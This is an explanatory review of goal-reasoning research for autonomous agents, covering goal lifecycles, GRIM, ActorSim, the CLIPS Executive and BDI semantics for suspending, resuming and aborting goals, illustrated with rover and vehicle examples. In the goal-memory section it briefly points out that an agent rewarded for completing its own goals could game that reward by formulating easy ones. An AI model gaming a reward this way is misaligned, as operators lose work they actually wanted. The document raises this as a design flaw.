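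A strategy can be as crude as selecting every goal that arrives, or it can involve a good deal of reasoning. M-ARTUE, an agent from the same group, scores each possible goal on three needs and weights each need by its current urgency. The needs are social (for instance, serving its operators), exploration and opportunity. In a preliminary study in one test domain, M-ARTUE did about as well as an agent that used knowledge specific to that domain.

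Roberts and colleagues also use the lifecycle to argue that an agent that deliberates must have at least two active goals. Suppose an agent has one goal, $\text{at}(y)$, and two ways to handle selecting it. If a stored rule settles the choice between them, the agent has not deliberated. Otherwise it has to adopt and work on a second, internal goal to make the decision, called a decision goal. This result follows almost directly from their definition of deliberation. A more informative corollary is that an agent without enough built-in or learned knowledge will be unable to resolve its decision goals, because working on a decision can raise a further decision about how to decide, and some rule has to end the chain.

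### A vehicle in a current

The paper's running example is an underwater or aerial vehicle that must travel from $x$ to $y$, so its goal is $\text{at}(y)$. A forecast of the current or wind gives it an expected path with a band around it. Staying in the band is a soft constraint, and staying inside a larger box around the whole area is a hard constraint. The real current differs from the forecast and pushes the vehicle sideways. It leaves the band, nears the edge of the box, crosses it, and then reaches $y$. Under the classical definition of a solution, this run is a success.

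Each of these moments is a notable event, which Roberts and colleagues define as an event that affects the agent in some way. The agent first evaluates the event to see whether it matters to the goal, and execution can continue in the meantime. If it does matter, the agent chooses among five responses:

- It can adjust its model of the world, which includes its own expectations. The vehicle might widen the band to match how much its actual path has varied.
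- It can repair the expansion, for example by allowing more time, by sending new bounds to the execution system, or by choosing behaviours that suit the stronger current.
- It can re-expand the goal, which means planning again from scratch. This would make sense if the vehicle found an obstacle on its route.
- It can defer the goal, if conditions are bad now but the goal still seems worth pursuing later.
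- It can formulate a new goal $g'$ and abandon $g$.

Repair and re-expansion leave the goal unchanged and revise only what the agent contributed. Deferral also keeps the goal, but it uses up time. If the rover defers site C until the next morning, $d_C$ stays unchanged in its memory even though the rover can no longer meet the sunset deadline. The model has no rule for when an agent should resume a deferred goal, so designers have to decide (the lifecycles for BDI agents treat suspension and resumption in more detail).

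Formulating $g'$ is the only response that replaces the goal, and it treats all replacements alike. If the rover erodes "high resolution" to "medium", the lifecycle records a new goal and an abandoned one, just as it would if the rover gave up photography to look for ice. Roberts and colleagues suggest storing each goal's parent, but only as one of several extra entries that may be useful. Four years later, Aha was still looking for a way to proceed when an agent can't process a goal in its current form, and suggested adding transformations like those in MIDCA.

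### Loosening one's own expectations

Adjusting the model looks like the mildest response, since it changes neither the goal nor the plan. Roberts and colleagues point out that it resolves nothing by itself and that further refinement must follow. In their example, the vehicle widens the band internally but doesn't pass the new bounds to its execution system. From then on, it ignores any deviation inside the wider band.

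In a hypothetical case, the band extends 2 metres to either side of the expected path, and the edge of the box is 10 metres from that path. The current pushes the vehicle 3 metres off course, and the agent widens the band to 4 metres. At 5 metres it widens the band to 6, and at 7 metres to 8. Each adjustment fits the data, but none steers the vehicle back, so the agent doesn't have to act until the vehicle reaches the edge of the box. If the agent had repaired its plan at 3 metres, it would have had 7 metres in which to correct its course.

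But a band that is too narrow produces false alarms, each of which delays the agent and may lead it to abandon a working plan. The same laboratory faced this problem with a real underwater vehicle. The vehicle's planner, which Aha describes, predicts ranges of acceptable values instead of single values, so that sensor noise doesn't register as a discrepancy. In six trials in Chesapeake Bay, these generous ranges tolerated all the noise the vehicle encountered, though the water was calm. The ranges were part of the plan before the vehicle set off, whereas an agent that widens the band in response to its own deviation is using the error it should detect to decide how much error to accept.

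A hard constraint that the agent may not adjust limits the damage. In the example, the box is the only such constraint, and the vehicle has little room left to act by the time it reaches the box's edge.

### Goal memory

An agent with many goals also has to decide which to work on. The model supports this choice with a goal memory, a table with a row for each goal and a column for each criterion. The first column is priority, which can change with the agent's situation. The second is inertia, a bias against changing a goal's mode because of earlier commitments. The third scores the mode itself, so that goals closer to execution count for more. The remaining columns measure how well the current expansion would achieve the goal, on criteria such as cost, risk or time.

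Inertia keeps an agent from switching back and forth between goals. Without it, a rover halfway to site B might turn around whenever another site scored slightly higher, and turn back when the scores changed again. Roberts and colleagues make inertia depend on the goal's mode, its number of expansions, the time since it last changed mode, the number of changes so far, and the resources already committed. They give no formula, and it isn't clear whether a goal that has stayed in one mode for a long time should be harder or easier to change.

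They then state the whole problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty in which the outcome of each choice depends only on the current state. Here the state is the goal memory $M$, and the choices are the strategies $r$, such as select, repair or defer. $T(M, r, M')$ is the probability that applying strategy $r$ to memory $M$ leads to memory $M'$, and $\text{rew}(M, r)$ is the immediate reward. With a discount factor $\gamma$ (unrelated to the transition function $\gamma$ of classical planning) between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less, the best achievable value of a memory state is

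$$V^*(M) = \max_{r} \Big( \text{rew}(M, r) + \gamma \sum_{M'} T(M, r, M')\, V^*(M') \Big)$$

In each state, the optimal policy picks the strategy that attains this maximum. Deferring a goal, for example, may bring no reward now but lead to a memory state with a higher value, because the agent is then free to finish something else. If the agent doesn't know $T$ or the rewards, it can try to learn a policy by reinforcement learning.

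Roberts and colleagues concede that these assumptions are too limiting for integrated robotics, and the model has two other problems. First, whether the drive to site B succeeds depends on the weather, which the goal memory doesn't record unless one of the quality measures happens to reflect it. Without that information, the state alone doesn't determine the probabilities, although the model requires it to. Second, the table is very large. Ten goals with six modes each give $6^{10}$, or about 60 million, combinations of modes, even before counting the other columns.

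The objective depends most on where the rewards come from. The model assumes that completing a goal has intrinsic value for the agent, so an agent that also formulates its own goals could collect reward by formulating easy ones and completing them. To prevent this, the reward would have to depend on what the operator wants, which is the information that was already missing.

### Replanning and goal-driven autonomy as special cases

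Roberts and colleagues show that the lifecycle can describe existing kinds of agent by fixing some of the strategies. In a replanning agent, someone outside the agent formulates the goal, and selection is automatic. The agent expands the goal by calling a planner, commits to the one plan the planner returns, and dispatches it. If the world doesn't match the plan, the agent adjusts its model and re-expands the same goal. It never defers a goal or formulates a new one. Roberts and colleagues place an earlier system for underwater inspection in this class because it responds to surprises by updating its map and replanning for a fixed set of goals.

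Goal-driven autonomy uses more of the lifecycle. In the evaluate strategy, the agent looks for surprises and tries to explain them, after which it may adjust its model, formulate a new goal and drop the old one. The new goal then starts at the beginning of the lifecycle and competes with the others. Aha explains that the lifecycle was developed because goal-driven autonomy has no explicit constraints on goals and no process for suspending or revising a goal whose plan the agent can't execute.

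Oversubscription planning fits as well, with a single algorithm that carries out select, expand and commit in one step.

These reconstructions give researchers a common vocabulary and make it easy to see what a given agent can't do. But they are weak evidence that the model is correct, because the lifecycle could probably describe any agent with goals, since a strategy may be a fixed rule, a learned policy or nothing at all.

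### Robot teams after a disaster

The 2014 paper contains no experiment. It announces three projects, on underwater vehicles, aircraft that fly alongside human pilots, and robot teams that gather information after a disaster. By Aha's account, the first used goal-driven autonomy and the second a substantial modification of it, so of the three, only the disaster project tested the lifecycle.

*Coordinating Robot Teams for Disaster Relief* (Roberts, Apker and colleagues, 2015) is one of the first papers about a team of air and ground vehicles that surveys an area and finds survivors. In the design that Aha describes, an operator issues goals with constraints. A central mission manager selects a goal, expands it, commits to a plan and turns the plan into a schedule. Each vehicle then receives a finite state automaton, a table of behaviours and the observations that make the vehicle switch between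 them. Software generates the automaton from a temporal logic specification and guarantees that the automaton satisfies it. This guarantee covers how a vehicle pursues a goal, but not the mission manager's choice of goal. Choosing the goals first also keeps the specifications small, because generating the automata for a large team all at once would take too much computation.

In 2016, Johnson and colleagues built a variant called Goal Reasoning with Information Measures (GRIM), which evaluates every goal by a single number, the remaining uncertainty about an area. In simulation, two vehicles must survey an airport and two office buildings, find an important person and set up communications. GRIM approximates the uncertainty by the length of the search path that the vehicles have yet to cover.

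- At formulation, each survey goal receives a limit on how much uncertainty may remain at each point in time, including a deadline.
- GRIM selects the airport survey and expands it into four plans, with one or two vehicles at a normal or fast pace, and predicts for each how uncertainty will fall.
- It commits to one plan and dispatches it with an expected curve and a worst-case curve.
- During execution it plots the actual uncertainty against these curves.

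When the vehicles reach the worst-case bound, GRIM evaluates the situation. It drops the goal as finished if the survey is complete, or as failed if the goal's own limits have been exceeded. If only the execution bounds have been exceeded, it either repairs the plan by changing its parameters or expands the goal again.

Johnson and colleagues ran simulations in which they removed resolve strategies from GRIM. Aha reports that the strategies improved performance and let GRIM complete more goals under uncertain and changing conditions, but he gives no figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. A vehicle with a fogged camera would also reduce the uncertainty by following its path, even if the camera detected nothing. Aha suggests measuring the area the sensors have actually covered.

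He also expects that GRIM would detect problems sooner if it could revise its expectations when a survey runs slowly, because a more pessimistic forecast would show earlier that the survey will miss its deadline. Revising expectations hid the problem in the waypoint example because the vehicle in the current used a single band as both the forecast and the test. GRIM keeps its forecast separate from the limits on the goal, so it could revise the forecast without changing those limits.

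### ActorSim

The group runs experiments of this kind in ActorSim, a Java toolkit that lets users plug in different planners and simulators. GRIM runs on it. *Goal Lifecycle Networks for Robotics* (Roberts, Hiatt and colleagues, 2021) extends the model from single goals to a network of goals with an order among them. Each node in the network has a mode, and the agent solves the problem by applying strategies until no goals are left. A network that contains a maintenance goal never becomes empty, and Roberts and colleagues leave that case to future work.

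In a loop, ActorSim updates its memory from what the agent perceives, finds the strategies that apply, ranks them by the priorities and ordering of the goals, and applies them. A separate program carries out the dispatched actions and reports each as a success, a failure or an interruption.

Roberts and colleagues demonstrated the system in three simulations, after pandemic restrictions kept them away from their robots. A two-armed robot sorted four cans into two bins, and three small quadrotors inspected three points. The third and largest used the RoboCup Rescue simulator, which models a city just after a disaster. Six agents from the police, ambulance and fire services helped civilians reach a refuge, using 71 strategies, roughly ten for each of seven types of goal.

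The rescue demonstration also shows how a goal can be deferred. A goal to explore a building stays in formulated mode until an agent is free. If a more urgent goal takes that agent away, an evaluate strategy returns the first goal to formulated mode, where it waits for an agent again. Urgency follows a fixed order. Ambulances dig out trapped colleagues before civilians, dig out civilians before transporting them, and transport civilians before exploring new buildings. The three demonstrations show that very different robots can use the same lifecycle, but Roberts and colleagues didn't compare any of them with a system that lacked it.

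Programmers originally had to write these strategies in Java. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (Brameld, Castro and colleagues, 2024) describes a way for a person to teach them to the agent instead. The agent starts with a rule that assigns no goal to anything. When the trainer sees a buried fire crew without a goal, she pauses the simulation, assigns the goal "unbury" and marks being buried as the property that justifies it. The system adds an exception to the rule and stores the case. If the rule later fails on a new case, the system shows the trainer both cases, and she points out the relevant difference. She also teaches the agent which types of goal take priority.

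Brameld and colleagues started with a small test city, added a rule on a map of Kobe, and ran the result on Montreal, where it needed no further changes.

| Map | Civilians | Agents | Buildings | Goals created |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test city | 5 | 3 | 37 | 99 |
| Kobe | 200 | 90 | 757 | 1,305 |
| Montreal | 100 | 36 | 927 | 1,380 |

Brameld and colleagues conclude, from what they call preliminary results, that ActorSim can now manage at least ten times as many goals as before. However, their table counts the goals that the system created, and they don't report how many it achieved or how many civilians survived. Since one rule creates a scouting goal for every unscouted building, much of the growth probably reflects the size of the maps. The system took between one and ten seconds to respond, but the RoboCup competition skips the turn of any agent that takes longer than one second. They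 attribute the delay to unoptimised code.

### The CLIPS Executive

*Goal Reasoning in the CLIPS Executive for Integrated Planning and Execution* (Niemueller, Hofmann and Lakemeyer, 2019), from RWTH Aachen University, turns the lifecycle into a control system for factory robots. The system is built on CLIPS, a rule-based programming language, and logs when and why each rule fired. In one test domain, a simulated factory, three robots fill orders within set time windows. More orders come in than the robots can fill, so they have to choose which ones to fill.

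The Aachen version changes the lifecycle in several ways. A finished goal is first marked completed or failed, and the system then evaluates what the result means for its world model. A final mode, retracted, releases the goal's resources. The agent can also reject a goal before committing to a plan for it. Typically it formulates many candidate goals, selects one or a few, and rejects the rest. A reader of the record can therefore distinguish a goal the robots tried and failed to achieve from one they never attempted.

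An achievement goal can't return to an earlier mode, which rules out deferral and re-expansion as the 2014 model defines them. Instead, the designer arranges goals in trees. One type of parent goal repeats a failed subgoal up to a set number of times, another tries its subgoals until one succeeds, and a third gives a subgoal a time limit. The original lifecycle lets the agent loop back at run time, but in the Aachen version the designer has to provide for second attempts in advance. This makes the robots easier to predict but somewhat less flexible when a failure is of a kind the designer didn't foresee.

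Maintenance goals are the exception. After selecting one, the agent monitors its condition and creates a subgoal to restore the condition if it becomes false. The agent can then select the maintenance goal again. The rover would recharge after its charge dropped below the reserve, which satisfies $\Box\Diamond(\text{charge} > \text{reserve})$ but not $\Box(\text{charge} > \text{reserve})$. To get the stronger property, the designer would have to set the recharging threshold well above the true reserve.

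The system has had several successors, mostly around the RoboCup Logistics League, a competition in which teams of robots manufacture products to order. *Multi-Agent Goal Reasoning with the CLIPS Executive* (Hofmann, Viehmann and colleagues) presents an agent for several robots that uses the system to handle problems such as a broken machine or a failed grasp. *Towards Using Promises for Multi-Agent Cooperation in Goal Reasoning* (Swoboda, Hofmann and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents coordinate their goals by making promises to each other. *Making Robots Play by the Rules* (2025) presents the latest version, a new implementation for ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. Its developers have again used it to build an agent for the league.

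### Rules in place of a policy

None of these systems chooses its strategies by solving the decision process that Roberts and colleagues defined in 2014. GRIM reacts when a curve crosses a bound, ActorSim follows an order of goals set by a designer or trainer, and the CLIPS Executive uses rules written for each domain. As late as 2018, Aha wrote that his group's lifecycle agents assumed a single goal node and had only one algorithm for each strategy. Such an agent has no use for priority or inertia because it has only one goal. The later systems handle many goals, but they settle conflicts by fixed precedence and don't estimate the later drawbacks of changing goals.

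That estimate would matter on long missions. Wilson and Aha write in the *Proceedings of the Ninth Goal Reasoning Workshop* that their earlier underwater vehicles picked one goal at a time in reaction to events, ignored costs when judging a goal's worth, and did not consider how changing a short-term goal would affect the whole mission. They set out to build a model that considers this effect. A vehicle that retreats from every suspicious noise, for instance, may make a defensible choice each time and still return without surveying anything.

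## How does an agent suspend, resume or abort a goal?

An agent that postpones or gives up a goal also has to deal with the work it has already started. Suppose the rover is at site C when its battery runs low. It has raised its camera mast, taken two of the six frames for the high-resolution image, and booked a slot on a passing orbiter to send the result. A subgoal to keep the camera warm is still running. If the rover simply deletes $d_C$, it drives off with its mast up, the orbiter keeps a slot free that the rover won't use, and the heater goes on draining the battery. Pausing causes a further problem, because the shadows at site C will have moved by the time the rover returns, and the last four frames may not match the first two.

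BDI researchers distinguish between dropping, aborting and suspending a goal. Dropping a goal means stopping all work on it and discarding it without clean-up. Aborting a goal means carrying out clean-up steps, such as lowering a mast, before discarding it. Suspending a goal means setting it aside, possibly after some clean-up, so that the agent can resume it later. Harland, Morley and colleagues (2015), in *Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents*, accept dropping a goal when it has succeeded or become irrelevant, or when an emergency leaves no time for clean-up, but otherwise prefer aborting. They also distinguish clean-up from undoing. An agent that acts in the world often can't reverse what it has done, and trying to may do harm, so clean-up should aim for a stable state and free resources where possible.

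### From two states to five

An operational semantics is a set of rules that lists every step a program may take and the conditions for taking it. A reader who knows the program's current state can use the rules to work out what it can do next without running it. *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) covers how to build aborts into a BDI agent, whether the agent itself or another agent wants the task to stop. *Suspending and Resuming Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2008) does the same for pausing, assuming that no abort happens in the meantime. Both papers cover only achievement goals.

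In 2008, van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff proposed a framework to unify the types of goal that agent programmers use, in which every goal is either suspended or active, roughly meaning that the agent is executing a plan for it. *An operational semantics for the goal life-cycle in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2013; in print 2014) kept the framework's general approach but objected that a new goal should not start out suspended. An interrupted goal may leave the agent with something to clean up or resume, unlike a goal it hasn't begun.

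Their own semantics has four ordinary states. A goal is Pending before the agent starts on it, Active while the agent pursues it, and Suspended while the agent has set it aside. Monitoring is for maintenance goals whose condition holds. A fifth state, Aborting, is for goals whose clean-up is still running. They wrote the rules in CAN, an abstract language for BDI agents that doesn't depend on any particular programming platform.

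An achievement goal, one of the two basic types of goal in the semantics, has the form $\text{achieve}(\kappa, \text{succ}, \text{fail})$. The context $\kappa$ must hold before the agent can start, and the goal ends when either the success condition or the failure condition becomes true. For example, a goal to explore a Martian rock named Soufflé can start at dawn, succeeds when the rover has explored the rock, and fails if dusk comes first. If a plan finishes and neither condition holds, the agent looks for another plan.

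Harland and colleagues express procedural goals, which they call "perform" goals, as achievement goals whose success condition is that one of the goal's plans has finished. An agent with three copies of a perform goal carries out the procedure three times, whereas one plan may satisfy three copies of an ordinary achievement goal.

A maintenance goal has the form $\text{maintain}(\kappa, C, R, P, \text{succ}, \text{fail})$, where $C$ is the condition to keep true. If $C$ becomes false, the agent adopts the recovery goal $R$, and if it predicts that $C$ will become false, it adopts the preventative goal $P$. In one example, $C$ is a charge of at least 10%, $R$ is to charge to at least 30%, and $P$ is to charge to at least 60%. With good enough predictions, the preventative goal can keep $C$ true throughout ($\Box C$), whereas the CLIPS Executive repairs a condition only after it has failed.

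These are the operations that move a goal between states:

| Operation | Type of goal | Change of state | Condition and effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider | Both | New → Pending | The agent decides to take up the goal |
| Activate | Achievement | Pending → Active | $\kappa$ holds and the agent decides to start; it looks for a plan |
| Activate | Maintenance | Pending → Monitoring | $\kappa$ holds and the agent decides to start; it begins to watch $C$ |
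| Respond | Maintenance | Monitoring → Active | $C$ is false, or the agent predicts that it will be; it adopts $R$ or $P$ |
| Suspend | Both | Pending, Monitoring or Active → Suspended | The agent decides to pause, or a condition set by the designer holds |
| Reconsider | Both | Suspended → Pending | The agent decides to think again; it discards the old plan |
| Reactivate | Achievement | Suspended → Active | The agent decides to continue; it looks for a plan |
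| Reactivate | Maintenance | Suspended or Active → Monitoring | The agent decides to watch $C$ again, or $R$ or $P$ has succeeded |
| Re-respond | Maintenance | Suspended → Active | $C$ still needs attention; the agent resumes $R$ or $P$ |
| Abort | Both | Pending or Monitoring → gone; Active or Suspended → Aborting → gone | The agent decides to give up; it cleans up if it had started any work |
| Drop | Both | Any state except Aborting → gone | The goal has succeeded or failed, or the agent decides to discard it; no clean-up |

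Harland and colleagues deliberately leave out the agent's reasons for suspending, resuming or aborting a goal, including its commitment strategy, which determines how firmly it holds on to a goal. When the agent decides to suspend goal $I$, it adds $\text{suspend}(I)$ to its beliefs, and the rules describe only what happens next. The agent may also attach a reconsideration condition to a suspended goal, such as "the battery is full". When the condition becomes true, the agent reconsiders the goal but doesn't have to resume it.

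### Three rules

The agent's situation is a pair $\langle B, G \rangle$, where $B$ is its set of beliefs and $G$ is a set of records, one for each goal. A record $\langle I, \text{type}, \text{Rules}, \text{state}, \pi \rangle$ holds the goal's identifier $I$, its type, a list $\text{Rules}$ of condition-operation pairs, its state, and the plan in progress $\pi$, which is replaced by $\varepsilon$ if there is no plan. Only the state and the plan in a record can change.

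A transition rule has its premises above a line and the step they permit below it. This is the rule for suspension, without the type:

$$\frac{\langle c, \text{suspend} \rangle \in \text{Rules} \qquad B \models c \qquad \text{state} \in \{\text{Pending}, \text{Monitoring}, \text{Active}\}}{\langle I, \text{Rules}, \text{state}, \pi \rangle \longrightarrow \langle I, \text{Rules}, \text{Suspended}, \pi \rangle}$$

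A Pending, Monitoring or Active goal can become Suspended if its list pairs some condition $c$ with suspension and the agent's beliefs imply $c$, which is the premise $B \models c$. The goal's record keeps the plan. Every goal's list contains the pair $\langle \text{suspend}(I), \text{suspend} \rangle$, and a designer can add others. If the list for a science experiment pairs "the battery goal is active" with suspension, the rover always interrupts the experiment to charge.

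Resuming an achievement goal follows this rule:

$$\frac{\langle c, \text{reactivate} \rangle \in \text{Rules} \qquad B \models c}{\langle I, \text{Rules}, \text{Suspended}, \pi \rangle \longrightarrow \langle I, \text{Rules}, \text{Active}, \varepsilon \rangle}$$

The goal becomes Active again, but the rule discards the recorded plan, so the agent has to find a new one. It calls a procedure that takes the goal, the agent's current beliefs and its other goals and returns a plan, either from a library or by planning from scratch. The new plan can therefore take account of changes in the world. However, if the procedure returns a stored plan to be run from its first step, the rover will take all six frames again. If it returns no plan, another rule deletes the goal, so a passing cloud at the moment of resumption could mean that the scientists don't get their image. Harland and colleagues considered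 suspending the goal instead, but thought that agents would accumulate too many suspended goals.

For aborting, the first step is:

$$\frac{\langle c, \text{abort} \rangle \in \text{Rules} \qquad B \models c \qquad \text{state} \in \{\text{Active}, \text{Suspended}\}}{\langle I, \text{Rules}, \text{state}, \pi \rangle \longrightarrow \langle I, \text{Rules}, \text{Aborting}, \text{abort} \rangle}$$

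To abort a goal, the agent replaces the plan with the marker "abort", which makes the planning procedure return the clean-up steps. When those steps are finished, another rule deletes the record. No operation in the table applies to an Aborting goal, so the agent can't interrupt the clean-up or reverse the abort.

The drop rule deletes a failed goal without any clean-up. If the photograph goal fails at sunset, the rover leaves its mast up, unless the designer has arranged for it to abort the goal earlier. In a preliminary version of the work, *Operational Behaviour for Executing, Suspending, and Aborting Goals in BDI Agent Systems*, Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues had the agent run its clean-up steps whenever the success or failure condition became true in the middle of a plan. That seems safer for a robot, since a goal can succeed or fail while equipment is still in use.

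### Goal changes come before actions

The agent may execute a step of a plan only when its set of goals is stable, meaning that no goal can currently change state. This prevents it from working towards a goal that it believes someone has already achieved. Suppose another rover delivers the image of site C while $d_C$ is Suspended. Once the first rover believes this, the drop operation applies to $d_C$. Even if the rover reactivates the goal before dropping it, drop still applies, so the set isn't stable and no plan can run until the rover drops the goal.

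The check covers the success and failure conditions but not the context $\kappa$, which the agent tests when it activates a goal but not when it reactivates one. If $\kappa$ is "the sky is clear", the rover can resume under cloud unless the planning procedure considers the weather.

The same requirement can also stop the agent from acting. If $\text{suspend}(I)$ and $\text{reactivate}(I)$ are both among its beliefs, goal $I$ can always move from Active to Suspended or back, so the set of goals never becomes stable and the agent executes no plan for any goal. The agent's decision-making component therefore has to remove the old belief when it adds the new one, because the transition rules don't.

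### What happens to subgoals

When a plan reaches a step that is itself a goal, the agent creates a record for this subgoal, and the parent's plan waits. The subgoal's list contains the standard pairs and some extra ones that refer to the parent $p$:

$$\langle \text{drop}(p), \text{drop} \rangle,\ \langle \text{abort}(p), \text{abort} \rangle,\ \langle \text{suspend}(p), \text{suspend} \rangle,\ \langle \text{reactivate}(p), \text{reactivate} \rangle,\ \langle \text{reconsider}(p), \text{reconsider} \rangle$$

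If the rover suspends or aborts $d_C$, it does the same to the subgoal of keeping the camera warm. Suspending or aborting only the subgoal doesn't suspend or abort $d_C$. If the subgoal fails or the rover aborts it, the rover treats this as a failed step in pursuing $d_C$ and tries an alternative if there is one.

These pairs respond to the agent's beliefs about its decisions, not to the parent's state. If $d_C$ ends because its success condition becomes true, no rule adds $\text{drop}(d_C)$ to the beliefs, so as written the heating subgoal can persist after it is no longer needed. The rover can also suspend an experiment because the battery goal is active without adding the belief $\text{suspend}(I)$, in which case a subgoal of the experiment would continue. A designer can fix both problems by adding the missing beliefs or conditions.

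Maintenance goals are harder to pause. An agent watches $C$ only in the Monitoring state, so it does not protect the battery while the battery goal is suspended. If the agent suspends a maintenance goal while pursuing a recovery subgoal, that subgoal also needs a state. Thangarajah and colleagues had the agent abort it, whereas the 2013 rules keep it in the Suspended state so the agent can resume it. The 2013 rules also drop the maintenance goal if the recovery subgoal fails or the agent aborts it. One failed attempt to recharge would end the rover's effort to keep its battery charged, which is a poor policy unless a broken battery is the only possible cause of the failure.

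### A day on Mars

Harland and colleagues chose a Mars rover as their example partly because radio signals take between 8 and 42 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so nobody on Earth can steer it directly. They describe an incident with Sojourner, a rover that landed in 1997. Its orders for one day were to back up to a rock called Soufflé, place its spectrometer on the rock, take measurements, and then make a long drive to another rock. The rover positioned itself wrongly, so the spectrometer missed Soufflé, and the long drive took the rover away before anyone could correct the mistake. An achievement goal could have helped, because the agent would have kept looking for plans until the rover had useful measurements, provided it could recognise useless ones.

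In their own scenario, based on the rover Curiosity, the agent has four goals. In order of priority, they are to keep the battery above 10%, to return to base before dusk, to investigate any promising rock it sees, and to carry out the day's experiment, which has steps $p_1$ to $p_4$. The day runs as follows:

1. During $p_3$ the agent predicts that the charge will fall too low. The battery goal becomes Active, and the agent suspends the experiment and charges.
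2. The battery goal returns to Monitoring and the experiment becomes Active with an empty plan. The planning procedure returns $p_3; p_4$, exactly the part that was left.
3. Before the rover finishes $p_4$, it sees a promising rock. The agent suspends the experiment again and investigates the rock.
4. Dusk is near when the rover has finished with the rock, so the goal to return becomes Active. The agent aborts the experiment, saves the partial results and drives to base.

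In a second version the rover may stay out overnight if its battery and the weather forecast allow. It suspends both science goals, moves to a stable position and resumes them at dawn, while the battery goal stays in force. The rover doesn't send its partial results to Earth in the evening, so the designer has to schedule that separately. New orders that arrive in the morning may take priority over the unfinished work.

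Harland and colleagues checked the scenario with Orpheus, a prototype of about 750 lines of Prolog. They give no running times, and the scenario is small, with placeholder steps and plans that simple rules attach to each goal. The test shows that the rules of the semantics work together over one plausible day, but not how they behave with dozens of interacting goals. The semantics could also support proofs about agents, which they name as one of its uses, but they don't prove any theorems.

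### Clean-up methods for plans

The 2013 rules include clean-up for aborting a goal but not for suspending or resuming one. The 2015 article, which appeared in print in 2017, adds clean-up for both by attaching optional abort, suspend and resume methods to each plan, though it covers only achievement goals. In its example, an office assistant helps Alice, a researcher, submit a paper to a conference. The assistant reserves a paper number, tracks her progress on the abstract and the paper, and asks her manager for permission to publish. If Alice suspends the project, the assistant has to cancel the request to her manager, because her company grants permission only for active work. When she resumes, it has to send the request again. If she gives up, it has to cancel the request and then release the paper number.

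The order of these steps depends on the operation. The agent aborts from the bottom up, so that a plan's clean-up starts only when none of its subgoals is still active. A subgoal's clean-up may need something that the parent holds, as when lowering the mast requires power that the larger plan has reserved. In the notation of the article, $\text{to\_abort}(v)$ is true when the agent has decided to abort task $v$ or one of its ancestors, and the abort method of $v$ runs when

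$$\text{to\_abort}(v) \wedge \neg \exists v' \big(v = \text{parent}(v') \wedge \text{active}(v')\big)$$

An agent suspends a goal from the top down, because a plan's suspend method may abort everything below it. The agent therefore first freezes the goal and all the work beneath it, letting any single action already under way finish, and then runs the suspend methods. It also starts at the top when it resumes the goal.

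A plan can also have an in-condition, which must stay true while the plan runs. If it becomes false, the agent aborts the plan but keeps the goal and can try another plan. By default, the agent checks the in-condition before it resumes a plan. If the designer has written a resume method, that method runs first and should make the check itself.

The rover at site C could go through the following steps. Its plan has the in-condition that the site is in sunlight.

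1. The battery runs low. The agent freezes $d_C$, the plan and the heating subgoal, and lets the current exposure finish. The plan's suspend method lowers the mast and releases the orbiter slot, and the agent then suspends the heating subgoal.
2. While the rover charges, the shadow of a ridge moves across the site.
3. The agent decides to resume. Nobody else has delivered the image and the sun hasn't set, so $d_C$ is still open. The resume method finds the site in shadow and aborts the plan.
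4. The agent ends the heating subgoal, and then the plan's abort method stores the frames taken so far.
5. The agent picks another plan, which is to photograph the site from the sunlit eastern side. On the way the wheels slip, and the rover can no longer arrive before sunset. The agent aborts $d_C$ itself, cleans up after the second plan and doesn't try a third.

The rover should tell the scientists that there will be no image, but only at step 5. The 2013 article has a similar example, in which a rover notifies mission control when it abandons a science goal, and puts the notice in the goal's abort method. The 2015 article leaves out abort methods for goals, on the grounds that aborting a goal means aborting its current plan. But if the plan's abort method sent the notice, it would also send it at step 3, while the rover is still trying. The designer can avoid this by having the method check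 why it is running, but an abort method for the goal itself would be simpler.

The methods also rest on the strong assumption that they always terminate and never fail. Without this assumption, clean-up could itself need clean-up, and so on without end. If a method does fail, the agent stops executing it, so a jammed mast would stay up.

To implement this, Harland and colleagues translate the programmer's plans into a longer CAN program. Their only addition to CAN is a way to wait for a condition. Nearly every step in the new program waits until neither its task nor any ancestor of that task is about to stop, and extra goals run alongside to watch for signals to suspend or resume. The translation typically adds three goals and three plans to a goal with one plan. The article doesn't measure the overhead, and it leaves proofs to future work.

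Proofs, or at least more testing, would have been useful. Orpheus, by then about 1,100 lines long, ran Alice's project through several cases, and the printed trace for suspension doesn't match the design. The assistant cancels the paper number when Alice suspends the project, although the design calls for that step only on an abort. When she resumes, the assistant waits for her manager's answer to a request that it has cancelled and not sent again. The error may be in the printed trace rather than the program, but an operational semantics should help to rule out errors of this kind.

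### What agent platforms implement

Programmers usually write BDI agents on an existing platform, and the 2015 article compares six of these platforms. All six let an agent drop a goal, handle a failed one, and abort one, at least in the sense of ending it early. They differ in whether a programmer can attach clean-up steps and whether the agent can pause a goal.

| Platform | Clean-up method for failure | Clean-up method for aborting | Suspend and resume | Clean-up methods for suspending and resuming |
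|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOAL | No | No | No | No |
| GORITE | No | No | Yes | No |
| JACK | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jason | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Jadex | No | No | Yes | No |
| SPARK | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of the platforms had all the mechanisms that Harland and colleagues specify. The table probably understates Jadex's support for them, since the article mentions that Jadex programmers can fill in Java methods that run when a plan fails or aborts. In Jason, a programmer can imitate an abort by forcing the goal to fail, but has to write the clean-up code and call it explicitly.

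The platforms also differ in how they suspend goals. Jadex suspends a goal automatically when its context condition becomes false and returns it to the list of options when the condition becomes true again. In the rules of Harland and colleagues, the agent makes that decision, so it can suspend a goal because something more urgent has come up, a resource is short or a user asks. When Jadex suspends an achievement goal, it terminates the subgoals and plans beneath it and keeps a history to determine which plans to restart. The programmer therefore doesn't have to manage frozen plans, but a plan that has booked an orbiter slot will not release it on suspension unless the programmer arranges this separately.

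### Estimating progress

An agent that can suspend goals must also be able to choose which one to suspend. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, note that BDI systems usually treat a goal as either complete or incomplete. Their method estimates how far along a goal is from the resources its plans use and the effects those plans have. It also covers maintenance goals, which may never be complete in the usual sense. The resource estimates help an agent predict when it will violate a maintenance goal. If the rover predicts that finishing the image of site C will take the charge below its limit, it can suspend or abort $d_C$ before that happens.

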